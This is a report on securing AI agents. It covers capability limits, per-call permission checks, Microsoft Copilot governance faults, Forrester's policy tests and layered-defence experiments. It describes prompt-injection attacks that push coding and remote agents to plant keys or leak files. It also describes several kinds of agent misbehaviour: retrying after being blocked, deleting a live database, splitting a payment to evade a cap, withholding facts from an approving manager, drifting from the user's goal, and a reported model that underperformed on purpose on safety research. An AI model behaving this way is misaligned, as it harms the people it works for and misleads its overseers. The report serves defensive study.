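A service can tie a token to a private key and require proof with each request that the sender holds the key, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. This helps less when the agent runs on the same computer as the private key and can use the key too. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its restrictions requires such proof.

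### Recording who authorised an action

A request can pass through an application, an agent and several tools before it reaches a database, and the record of who authorised it may get lost. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) argues that logs should identify the person, the agent and the running process separately, instead of showing one shared service account. Each step should also exchange its credential for a narrower one, and the language model should never see a long-lived key.

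NIST, the US standards agency, published an analysis of agent identity on August 27, 2026. By Bhushan's account, it points towards ways to preserve and narrow authority as a request moves between systems. It emphasises short-lived credentials that work only with a named service and discusses transaction tokens, an emerging format that carries details of the original request from one service to the next.

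Restricting the key to a named service would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent used it at Railway, the service it was meant for. A key with a short lifetime might well have helped. If agents had their own identities, Railway could require a person to confirm an agent's deletions without requiring confirmation for ordinary scripts. That works only if the agent can't pick up a key that belongs to someone else.

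### Different permissions for different agents

A coding job needs permission to edit files, but not every agent working on it does. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built a system called CapScope around that difference. Suppose one agent runs a project's tests and another repairs the code. An attacker has tampered with a test so that its output asks for a new signing key in a source file. The key belongs to the attacker, who could then forge logins. CapScope handles the job as follows:

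1. Before any agent opens a file, a language model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the job will need.
2. CapScope turns that prediction into a fixed upper limit for the whole job.
3. The coordinating agent requests permissions for each helper. CapScope drops any that exceed the limit.
4. The test runner reads the attacker's message and tries to edit the source file. CapScope refuses, because only the repairing agent can write there.

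Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of action (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the details of the request, such as whether a file lies in a certain folder. A permission (e, φ′) is no broader than (e, φ) if

φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every possible request a

Permission to write to one file in a folder therefore fits within permission to write anywhere in that folder, so CapScope can check a version of the subset rule automatically. The coordinator may have read-only access and still grant write access to a helper, because the limit for the whole job governs what it can delegate. This lets the coordinator read a hostile file without being able to edit anything itself.

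Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs, with attacks hidden in five kinds of text. They ran each combination three times, which gave 75 runs for each set of permissions.

| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
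| CapScope, with permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the attacks used ordinary actions it didn't forbid, such as editing a project file. The single task policy had to allow everything the repair needed, which gave every agent that access. All three attacks that got past CapScope were in an instruction file that coding agents load automatically. An attack can succeed if a grant is wider than necessary or if the hostile text influences which permissions the coordinator requests.

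Agents using CapScope took more than twice as long as agents with no added limits, partly because they kept trying after a refusal. In 27 of the 34 runs where an agent attempted the attacker's action, it did so more than once. The study used one model, and the repair never required the action the attacker wanted. The result therefore doesn't cover attacks that need only the access an agent already has for its work.

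CapScope's agents still refer to files by name, and the system looks up whether they have permission. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Hardy's remedy. Its agent writes programs in Scala, where a capability is a value that the program must hold before it can, for example, open a file. A compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs, so if one line uses a tool the agent doesn't have, an earlier line that would have changed an account balance doesn't run either. On a benchmark of 392 tasks, the agent solved 76 percent, about the same as an ordinary agent.

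### Checking a grant at each tool call

In June 2026, Liu tested what happens when a system checks authority at the moment an agent calls a tool. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026, revised in November) uses 25 legitimate tasks and 18 scripted violations, such as using another user's data handle or reusing an old approval.

| Checks in force | Violations that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
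|---|---|---|
| None when the tool runs | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Checks on the connection, with every prompt approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same checks, with every prompt declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| Permission and context checked at each call | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The last row holds for two separately built systems, so the protection doesn't depend on one design. When Liu removed the check that matches each call to a grant, six violations got through, more than after any other removal. Human approval can't replace that check in Liu's design, because approving a call doesn't grant a missing permission. But Liu wrote both the rules and the test cases, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the software enforces the rules as intended.

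Liu also tried the two systems with live models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo. GPT-6.1 Sol never attempted an attack, though the hostile text reached it in 141 of 144 sessions. When nothing checked its calls, DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out four attacks, including a transfer of money to the attacker. With the checks on, it made ten calls aimed at an attacker's goal, and the systems blocked all of them. The checks added well under a millisecond to a typical call, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 4.6 seconds to answer a request. CapScope's delays therefore probably have little to do with looking up permissions.

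*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines permissions with a record of where data came from. It derives the agent's authority from the user's request alone. Each permission can limit the purpose, resource, details and budget, set an expiry date, and cap the number of times an agent may pass it on. Just before a tool runs, PACE checks the call's effects against those permissions and looks for a path from attacker-controlled or secret data to an unsafe action.

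Li and colleagues add another reason not to rely on approving a tool in advance. Two versions of an email tool can have identical code, which always sends whatever text the model gives it, but different written instructions. One version tells the model to use a fixed template, and the other tells it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who checks only the code can't tell them apart, but the difference appears when the agent is about to send the email.

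Across eight benchmarks and three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. In tests that switched off parts of the system, most of the security gain came from checking effects against permissions. An adaptive attacker failed on all 30 targets outside the agent's authority, but with only 30 attempts, the attacker's true success rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

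PACE has a strict version, for which Li and colleagues prove certain guarantees, and a looser one that can restore some blocked calls. All the experiments used the looser version, so the guarantees don't fully apply to the system tested. How much the strict version would reduce task completion is unknown.

### Harm within the grant

A capability token blocks an action outside its grant, whether the action came from an honest error or an injected instruction. The service decides without needing to know why the agent made the request, so it also allows mistaken or injected actions within the grant.

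A deletion in July 2026 shows how hard this can be to avoid. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, a developer reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had wiped a live Supabase database while repairing its structure. The agent used a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database using a disposable one. Prisma says its tool wipes the disposable database at the start of every run, without asking. The agent gave the live database's address as the disposable one's, and all 22 tables disappeared.

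The developer had given the agent production access for this work. A read-only token would have prevented the loss, but the agent couldn't have made the repair with it. Supabase runs on PostgreSQL, where the owner of a table can both alter and delete it, so the usual permissions can't allow one without the other. The agent could have worked on a copy, and a person could then have applied the finished change to production. DataTalks.Club had a similar problem, since Terraform needs permission to remove infrastructure to manage it.

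Composite violations also get through, because a token that limits each transfer to $1,000 would allow all five transfers in Forrester's example. A macaroon can include a limit on the total, but the service has to track the amount transferred to enforce it. PACE's permissions can include a budget for this purpose.

Data can leak through permitted steps too. In Liu's tests, an agent that could read a private note and write to another location could copy the text across, even when a direct transfer between the two was forbidden. A limit based on everything the agent had read stopped the leak but also blocked an unrelated meeting summary. Giving the agent a reference to the note instead of its text worked better, as hiding data in variables does in FIDES. However, the agent then couldn't show the note to a user entitled to see it.

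When a credential permits deletions, the best protection may be a delay like Railway's. It gives people 48 hours to notice a mistake, whatever caused it, provided the same credential can't cut the delay short.

### Predicting what a task will need

Somebody has to choose the permissions before the agent starts, when they know least about the job. In two of CapScope's 75 runs, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the code, and the repair failed. In two more, the test runner worked out the correct edit but couldn't make it, and the coordinator didn't pass it to the agent that could. These were repairs of a single bug in a small project, and Bouras and colleagues expect more omissions in large or long-running jobs.

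Liu's live tests had an unusual advantage because the permissions came from the benchmark's own solution to each task. The two systems still refused 40 calls unrelated to an attack. Most of these calls differed from the solution in a detail such as a meeting's title, time or channel. When there was no attack, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 19 of the 24 tasks without checks on its calls, and 16 or 17 with them.

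Liu replayed the recorded calls and found that 97 percent of the refused changes differed from the solution in substance rather than format. Loosening the rules to allow these changes would also have let four real attacks through. But a user may accept a meeting with a different title, and a rule that compares the agent's action with one correct answer doesn't measure whether a different action would also be acceptable.

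CapScope lets an agent ask a person for a missing permission, although this feature was switched off in the tests. If the predictions are often too narrow, these requests could bring back approval fatigue.

Users may also grant broad access at the start to avoid interruptions. A permission that is too narrow causes a visible failure within minutes, while one that is too broad can go unnoticed for months, as happened with the PocketOS key. A company can run a recurring job, such as a nightly report, on a copy of the data, record which permissions the agent uses and grant only those. A one-off repair can't be rehearsed this way, and the person granting access may not yet know what is broken.

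## Enterprise governance tools: Microsoft 365 Copilot and five tests of agent policy

A large company may have hundreds of agents and has to keep track of who owns them and what they may do. Many companies use a governance suite that lists the agents, records approvals, labels sensitive data, logs activity and shows the results on a dashboard. Some of these functions can stop an agent's action, while others only record or report it.

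### What a governance suite can stop

Microsoft's tools are a useful example because outsiders have tested parts of them. Agent 365, which became generally available in May 2026, lists and manages agents. Purview labels data and applies rules to it. Both cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files.

| Function | What administrators get | Can it stop an action? |
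|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of agents, their owners and where they run | Only if another control refuses unlisted agents |
| Approval | A record that someone allowed an agent | Only if users can't run the agent without it |
| Sensitivity label | A mark such as "Confidential" on a file or email | Only if the label encrypts the file or a rule acts on it |
| Activity log | A record of requests and the files involved | No |
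| Dashboard | A summary of settings and activity | No |

According to Microsoft (2026), Agent 365 can find OpenClaw on employees' Windows computers, and administrators can then use device policy to block the common ways of running it. Agent 365 can also restrict agents to approved web addresses. Microsoft planned a June preview of a runtime control that would block coding agents when they behave maliciously, for example by trying to steal data.

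Listing agents has been easier than managing them at scale. At the end of July, michev.info's *The sad state of governance APIs for Copilot and Agent 365* found that scripts using the supported interface could list an organisation's 251 agents but not change them. Administrators could still block agents by hand in the portal or use a test version of the interface. Scripts could change only five of the few dozen Copilot settings, and only through that test version.

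Microsoft requires an administrator to approve an agent before the organisation publishes it to everyone. Employees can also build agents and share them directly with colleagues without prior approval, and administrators can view those agents and block them later.

An approval record also leaves out agents that nobody submitted. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and found that some used reviews designed for six-month projects on work that takes days. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports that some teams stop asking for approval when it takes a month for a two-week experiment. The company may then record fewer risky projects because more of them go unreported.

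Labels are easy to mistake for protection. As Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, explains, a file can have the label "Highly Confidential" while no rule tells Copilot to leave it alone. Administrators have several ways to add one:

- A data loss prevention (DLP) rule stops Copilot from using the contents of files with a given label. It doesn't change who can open them, and it doesn't cover citations or files that users upload to Copilot themselves.
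- Encryption that withholds the right to extract text stops Copilot from reading the file anywhere.
- A setting on the label stops Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but Copilot can still use the file in Teams and Copilot Chat.

By November 2026, Microsoft had extended its data loss prevention (DLP) rules to Cowork, an agent within Copilot, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026). DLP rules that rely on labels can't protect unlabelled files. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) reports that a control to keep sensitive unlabelled files out of Cowork's answers was still planned, with release expected in January 2027.

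Since July 2026, a file that Copilot creates has inherited the highest sensitivity label among its sources, much as FIDES gives combined data the higher of its sources' secrecy levels. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, points out that this classifies what Copilot writes, and that controlling what it reads requires a DLP rule.

### Faults that administrators could not see

In 2025 and 2026, customers and researchers found three cases in which Microsoft 365 gave administrators a misleading picture of Copilot's activity or of their own DLP rules.

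| Fault | Known duration | Who found it | Repair | What administrators saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot used emails labelled "Confidential" | January 21 to at least February 10, 2026 | Customers | Microsoft began releasing a fix by February 10 | Correct labels and an active rule |
| New DLP rules did not block anything | Days, in 2026 | Tony Redmond, a Microsoft 365 specialist | The rules eventually began to work | A notice that synchronisation was complete |
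| The audit log omitted files that Copilot had read | About a year, to August 2025 | Michael Bargury, then Zack Korman | Microsoft scheduled the full fix for August 17, 2025 | Log entries with no file named |

The first fault affected companies with a DLP rule meant to stop Copilot from using confidential emails. Because of what Microsoft called a "code issue", Copilot still used those in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) says Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3, 13 days after the first customer report. TechInformed notes that the public notices left out when the defect began, how many organisations it affected and how many emails Copilot processed.

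Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. This limited the harm, since the emails were the user's own. But the rule was meant to keep the text away from Copilot, and it failed for about three weeks. Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which was true of the settings, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reports that customers had configured their labels and rules correctly. The writer for Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, whose own organisation was affected, noticed nothing until a reader pointed it out.

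The second fault was a delay before new rules took effect. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, tested one rule to stop Copilot from using external email and another to block file sharing with chosen people and domains. He expected the rules to take several hours to work, but they took days, even though Purview already showed that synchronisation was complete. Redmond attributes the delay to background processing. An administrator who relied on the synchronisation status would have announced the protection days before it took effect.

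Korman found the audit fault on July 4, 2025, while testing a product for the security company Pistachio. The log sometimes did not name a file that Copilot had summarised. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says this could happen by accident, or a dishonest employee could cause it deliberately. Bargury had already described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant* (2025).

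Microsoft fixed the flaw but told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. It also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. The reason it first gave was that customers had nothing to install. Customers therefore didn't need instructions, but they still had reason to know about the flaw, because a company investigating an employee who left in spring 2025 might rely on a log with missing entries. Such a company would have had little reason to doubt the log, since Microsoft tells customers with auditing on that Copilot's activity is logged automatically.

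Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a test run after the repair, in which Copilot summarised a document and the file appeared in the log. The test confirms the fix for one request, but the fix doesn't restore the missing entries.

The evidence for a fault in agent-access settings is much weaker. Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reported in 2025 that employees could still install some agents after administrators had blocked access for everyone. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed this, and other accounts attribute the problem to a different cause.

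Microsoft announced a deliberate exception later that year. *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) says that from December 15, these two Microsoft agents would stay available to everyone with a Copilot licence, even where administrators had set agent access to "No users". They would disappear from the menu but remain under "Tools", and administrators could still block each one separately in the agent inventory. An administrator who missed the notice could reasonably have believed that "No users" still blocked both agents.

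### Five payments under a $1,000 cap

Forrester's five tests concern failures that can happen even when every control is in force. The first, intent preservation, is the case of the agent that splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers to stay under a $1,000 cap. If aₖ is the amount of the k-th transfer, the policy checks only that

aₖ ≤ 1,000

A check on the running total would instead require

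a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ ≤ 1,000

| Transfer | Amount | Check on each transfer | Total if it and all earlier transfers go through | Check on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | Allowed | $1,000 | Allowed |
| 2 | $1,000 | Allowed | $2,000 | Blocked |
| 3 | $1,000 | Allowed | $3,000 | Blocked |
| 4 | $1,000 | Allowed | $4,000 | Blocked |
| 5 | $1,000 | Allowed | $5,000 | Blocked |

The company has to decide which transfers belong in the same total. If it adds up everything paid to one supplier in a day, it will block an agent that is properly paying five separate invoices of $1,000. Keeping a separate total for each invoice avoids this. The payment system also has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, five copies of the agent could send their transfers at once, and the system would check each one against a total of zero.

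Forrester describes a simpler rule that ties each payment to an invoice number and accepts only one per invoice. The system refuses the second transfer however many copies of the agent are running, without analysing the agent's plan. However, the rule also blocks legitimate instalments, such as three payments of $300 on the same invoice, which a running total would allow.

Both rules still let the first $1,000 through. To prevent this, the system can compare the full invoice amount with the cap before paying anything, and send a $5,000 invoice to a person. The agent must not be able to issue invoices, or it could replace one $5,000 invoice with five $1,000 invoices.

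### Bulk lookups, repeated contacts, missing facts and changed goals

In Forrester's second test, on aggregation, a support agent that may look up individual customers retrieves 200 records in separate queries and compiles them into a customer database that no employee could export. A limit on the number of records would catch this, but it could also stop an agent that has 200 tickets to answer. Requiring an open ticket for each lookup would prevent the agent from browsing customer records. If all 200 customers had written in, the company would also have to check where the agent put the combined data.

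In the third test, company policy limits outreach to one contact per customer per day. Five agents, each responsible for a different product, write to the same customer on the same day. Each agent has kept to the limit by its own count, but together they have broken the policy. The company can fix this by counting messages per customer instead of per agent, as long as every agent sends through the same system. An outside supplier's agent that sends its own emails would not appear in the count.

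In the test of oversight integrity, an agent asks a procurement manager to approve a supplier, mentioning its low price, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company. The agent leaves out a pending lawsuit and a quality audit that the supplier failed last quarter. The manager's approval is reasonable given what the agent told them, and the log correctly records it. Even a careful manager can't weigh facts that the agent has left out, so the problem isn't approval fatigue. The company could have the approval form take litigation and audit results directly from company records. That would work for facts the company knows to ask about, but not for an unusual problem that the agent found in its research.

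The last test is goal preservation. A user asks for the cheapest hosting provider that meets the company's requirements. During its research, the agent starts to give more weight to speed and, without taking any forbidden action, recommends a provider that costs 40 percent more but is quicker to set up. Software could compare the recommended provider's price with those of other compliant providers, because "cheapest" is measurable. A request for the "most suitable" provider would be much harder to check. The faster option may be worth knowing about, so the agent should report it alongside the cheapest one.

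A rule that forbids certain actions also can't catch an agent that quietly does poor work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done this on some safety research.

### Six vendor approaches

Forrester describes six ways vendors are trying to govern agents. It does not report testing individual products, so the middle column below is an assessment of how each approach should perform on the five tests.

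| Approach | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person defines the process in advance | Split payments, and missing facts if the form requires them | Covers only the steps someone foresaw |
| The platform plans and the agent carries out the steps | Split payments and bulk lookups that appear in the plan | Removes the agent's own planning |
| The platform checks the agent's plan before it runs | The same, if the agent keeps to its plan | Plans change, and some agents don't reveal one |
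| A gateway controls tools and credentials | Use of a forbidden tool | Can allow each step of a composite violation |
| Each agent has its own identity and permissions | Access outside the agent's role | Doesn't control how the agent uses permitted access |
| A monitor looks for unusual behaviour | Some bulk lookups and changes of goal | Can miss violations and stop harmless work |

A process defined in advance seems best for payments, because the steps rarely change and the invoice rule produces the same result whatever the agent intended. It would be a poor fit for the hosting research, where the agent has to decide what to look at next. Having the platform write the plan is more flexible, but Forrester warns that the agent then becomes little more than "a glorified function call". A company that bought the agent for its ability to plan would no longer be using that ability.

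Checking the agent's own plan keeps more of that value. The platform can review the plan before the agent acts, much as CaMeLoT examines a program before it runs, and then block it, send it to a person or narrow its scope. Forrester thinks this approach could become a standard if platforms give less trust to agents that hide their plans. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to reveal their agents' plans. The agent must still follow the approved plan, but a research task often changes with what the agent reads.

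Large cloud companies are strongest at identity and permissions, because they already manage logins for their customers. Much of Agent 365 focuses on these controls. They are useful against an agent that tries to access data outside its role, but none of Forrester's five tests requires an agent to do this, so a company could score well on access control and still fail all five.

Behaviour monitors may be the only practical option for a supplier's agent that doesn't expose its plan. Some can stop a run partway through. Their value depends on their error rates, which Forrester doesn't give.

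### What executives believe and what companies enforce

Articles about agent governance often repeat two figures from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. According to the report, 82 percent of executives are confident that their policies protect against unauthorised agent actions, and only 14.4 percent of organisations have full approval for their agents.

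Accounts of the sample differ. Gravitee (2026) says the research covered 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) adds that the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain in December 2025, all at firms with at least 250 staff. SidClaw, in *88% of orgs had AI agent incidents*, describes a sample of more than 900 executives and technical practitioners, and Claw Times puts it at 919. The larger number may include a second group of technical staff. If so, different people may have answered the questions about confidence and approval.

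Claw Times also lists the 82 percent figure under a separate VentureBeat survey, so a reader could easily count one result as two.

The 14.4 percent approval figure is ambiguous too. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes it as the share with "full security/IT approval for agents going live". The other 85.6 percent could therefore include a company that approves nine agents out of ten. If the same people answered both questions, at least 67.6 percent (82 minus 14.4) were confident without full approval. They could still be right, because a company can enforce strict limits on every agent without formally approving them. Neither figure measures whether a policy has blocked anything.

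Two sources give opposite meanings to another number from the report. Gravitee's press release says that 47 percent of agents are not actively monitored or secured, while Intelligibberish says that 47.1 percent are monitored or secured. The press release uses its version to estimate that 1.5 million agents are "at risk of going rogue", which treats a lack of monitoring as evidence of danger.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is more useful because it covers what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports the online responses of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Only 11 percent said their organisation automatically blocks the action. Another 38 percent said theirs requires human approval, so about half stop or pause the action, while 24 percent said theirs requires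 only a log entry. Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In the same survey, 68 percent of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82 percent had discovered unknown ones in the past year, so at least half were in both groups. Some respondents may have become confident because a new inventory had just found the missing agents, though the Alliance treats the two results as a contradiction.

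Confidence also varies a lot with the question and who answers it. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from the login company Okta, found that 90 percent of executives were confident in their visibility into AI tools. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that only 47 percent of 306 security leaders were confident that they could identify every agent. Identifying every agent is a stricter test than general visibility, and security staff may know more about the gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises are in time to trust phase*, commissioned by another vendor, Strata Identity, found that 84 percent of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of agent behaviour or access.

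VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* surveyed 107 companies in June 2026. Respondents rated their security tools 4.2 out of 5 on average, although 54 percent reported an incident or near-miss. About half enforced limited permissions at runtime, and 30 percent isolated their highest-risk agents. Companies with more than 1,000 employees isolated these agents less often than smaller companies did, and reported more incidents. But respondents chose to take part, only 82 rated their tools, and a near-miss can mean that the tools worked.

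IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) reports that 60 percent of security leaders lack basic ways to contain agents and 35 percent can't shut down a rogue one. It gives neither the sample nor the questions, so these figures should be given less weight.

Together, the surveys make it likely that many companies record more than they enforce. They can't establish the size of the gap, because nearly all rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations and many of the sponsors sell products meant to close it. None of the surveys involved attempting a forbidden action to see what would happen.

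### What inventories and logs are good for

A company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. When researchers disclose a flaw in a program such as OpenClaw, the security team can use an inventory to find which computers need attention that day. Microsoft also announced that Agent 365 would show the tool servers, identities and cloud resources connected to each agent, which would help a team estimate in advance how far the damage from a failure or attack could spread.

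Recording an owner for each agent also helps. IDC imagines a security chief getting a call at two in the morning because an agent has done something nobody remembers approving. If the agent has a named owner, the team knows whom to ask and who can decide whether to shut it down.

Logs are most valuable after a failure. Anthropic found its four evaluation incidents by searching old transcripts, months after the first incident. If a company learns that an employee copied files before joining a competitor, an accurate record of what Copilot read can show which files to worry about. Courts may also want that record. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that detailed logs could widen the search for documents in a lawsuit, which would add to a company's costs but also make the evidence more complete.

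These benefits depend on accurate records and don't replace enforcement. In TechRadar's *A live operational risk*, an executive at the security vendor Exabeam describes risk registers that list a problem as "mitigated" while the agent still has broad permissions and nobody monitors its behaviour.

### Testing whether a control is in force

The most direct test is to attempt something the control should forbid, using invented data in case the attempt succeeds. Bertram recommends comparing Copilot's answers before and after a rule takes effect. With a check of the log added, the procedure is:

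1. Create two files about fictional projects and give a test user permission to open both.
2. Ask Copilot about each file and confirm that it can answer.
3. Label one file as confidential and switch on the rule.
4. Repeat the same requests until Copilot refuses to use the labelled file. It should still answer from the other one.
5. Find the log entry for each request and check that it names the right file.

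The second step matters because Copilot might refuse for an unrelated reason, such as not having indexed the file yet. The unlabelled file shows whether the rule blocks too much. The date of the first refusal is also a better record of when protection began than the date on Purview's synchronisation notice.

| Did the system block the action? | Did the log record it correctly? | What the company has learned |
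|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The control worked in this case |
| Yes | No | The control worked, but an investigator could miss the attempt |
| No | Yes | The company can find the action afterwards but can't prevent it |
| No | No | The company has neither protection nor a reliable record |

A successful test shows only that the rule works in the folder and application tested. During the confidential-email fault, a test on an inbox message would probably have passed, because the fault seems to have affected only Sent Items and Drafts. The test should therefore cover each folder and application the rule is supposed to protect. It should also run on a schedule. Microsoft can change Copilot without any action by the customer, so a rule that worked in December may fail in January.

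Detecting an occasional fault requires repeated tests. If a log omits the file in 5 percent of requests, 20 independent tests have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one omission, and 59 tests have a 95 percent chance. The tests should also vary the wording of the request, because the audit fault depended partly on how the user phrased it.

The security team can test an inventory by installing a harmless unregistered agent on a spare computer and timing how long it takes to appear. Comparing the list with network traffic and bills from AI suppliers may also reveal agents that the inventory tool missed. The team also needs to test the shutdown control, which it can do by starting a long task, ordering the agent to stop, and confirming that its processes have ended and its credentials no longer work.

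A company can run Forrester's tests in the same way. For the payment cap, it could set a $1 limit in a test account and give the agent a $5 invoice. The agent may split the invoice into five $1 payments, which the dashboard would show as compliant, so the tester has to check the total that left the account.

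## Experiments that measure several layers on the same attacks

Researchers can measure how much a control adds to the others already in place by running several defences against the same attacks while the agent does the same work. Testing one control by itself, as a company can do with a Copilot rule, doesn't show this.

### Eleven attacks and the controls that were missing

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Cursor and Microsoft 365 Copilot, rather than running an experiment. For each attack, it lists the established security principles that the product failed to follow.

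| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that exposed a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data goes only where the policy allows | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every action passes through a check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Nobody can alter the trusted parts of the system through the agent | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to misread prompts and make mistakes | 2 |

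The counts are approximate, because some of the paper's case descriptions name more principles than its summary does.

The Cursor case shows why information flow comes first. A malicious ticket could make the agent leak secrets from the code repository and cloud keys stored elsewhere on the developer's computer. The paper suggests limiting the agent to the repository it is working on. That would have protected the cloud keys but not the secrets in the repository, which the agent could still read. A sandbox controls which data an agent can access, but not how the agent uses that data afterwards. Information-flow tracking can restrict that use, for example by allowing location data to leave the company only in anonymised form.

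Nobody reran the eleven attacks with the proposed controls in place, so the analysis is expert judgement about what would have helped. The ranking also depends on the choice of cases. All eleven involve an outside attacker, and most involve data theft. If the cases had been accidental database deletions, least privilege would probably have ranked first.

### Which layer stopped the attack

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because the software around the model blocks the action. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separated these two causes by recording everything that passed between the agent software and the model. Han tested three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with the same five models. In each of 900 runs, a remote agent tried to get the target agent to hand over decoy files.

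| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50% |
| The model started, then stopped by itself | 124 | 14% |
| The model complied, but the agent software blocked it | 82 | 9% |
| The attacker got the files | 243 | 27% |

The model complied fully in 325 runs, and the agent software stopped about a quarter of them. After a block, the model often tried another way to get the same result. A rule that covers one tool therefore does little if another tool can do the same job.

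The attacker got the files in 12 percent of runs with Hermes, 24 percent with OpenClaw and 45 percent with Claude Code. Models refused more often in Claude Code than in OpenClaw (46 percent against 35 percent), so refusal rates alone would wrongly have made Claude Code look safer than OpenClaw.

Hermes did best partly because it adds a warning that the remote sender is untrusted. When Han replaced this warning with neutral wording for one model, successful attacks rose from none to 12 in 20 runs. Han tested the case where the three programs had differed most, so the usual effect is probably smaller. A model can also ignore the warning, since it is only text, whereas FIDES enforces its labels with a fixed rule.

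These figures don't rank the products for ordinary use. Claude Code has no built-in support for messages from other agents, so it added no warning. Han also designed the attacks to produce a mixture of outcomes, so the 27 percent is weak evidence of how often real attacks succeed.

### Looking inside a command as it runs

Most runtime checks read the command that an agent proposes, which may not reveal everything the program will do, as with the deployment tool that also overwrote a project's source code. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, put the check lower down, at the system call. This is the request that a program makes to the operating system when it wants to open a file, start another program or use the network. AgentBouncer handles each one as follows:

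1. The operating system pauses the request before carrying it out.
2. AgentBouncer looks for a matching decision from earlier in the run, or a match in a list of 60 generally safe operations.
3. If it finds neither, a language model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The less obvious the need, the surer the model must be that the request is safe.
4. A refused request fails with a permission error, and the rest of the program can carry on.

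An average task produced 28,167 requests, and the language model judged only about eight of them. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to a task that otherwise took about a minute, and cost less than half a cent.

Joos and Pradel tested it while an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna fixed real software bugs. They created 340 attacks by combining 85 harmful goals with four routes of attack: the task description, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine and a tampered code repository.

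| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% | None |
| LlamaGuard on the prompt | The task description | 84.1% | 75.3% | Not applicable |
| DRIFT | Whether each command fits a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel | Program activity, after it happens | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
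| AgentSpec | Commands, against fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard on tool calls | Each command, using a model | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentBouncer | Each system call, before it happens | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.3% |

The tests without attacks used only 85 bugs, so differences of a few points in the fourth column mean little, though large ones do matter. LlamaGuard on tool calls stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but by refusing most of what the agent tried, so the agent fixed almost no bugs.

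DRIFT failed against every attack that came through a tool, script or repository, because the harmful part never appeared in a command. AgentSentinel could observe such activity, but it killed the program only after the damage was complete in 24 attacks and partly done in 37 more.

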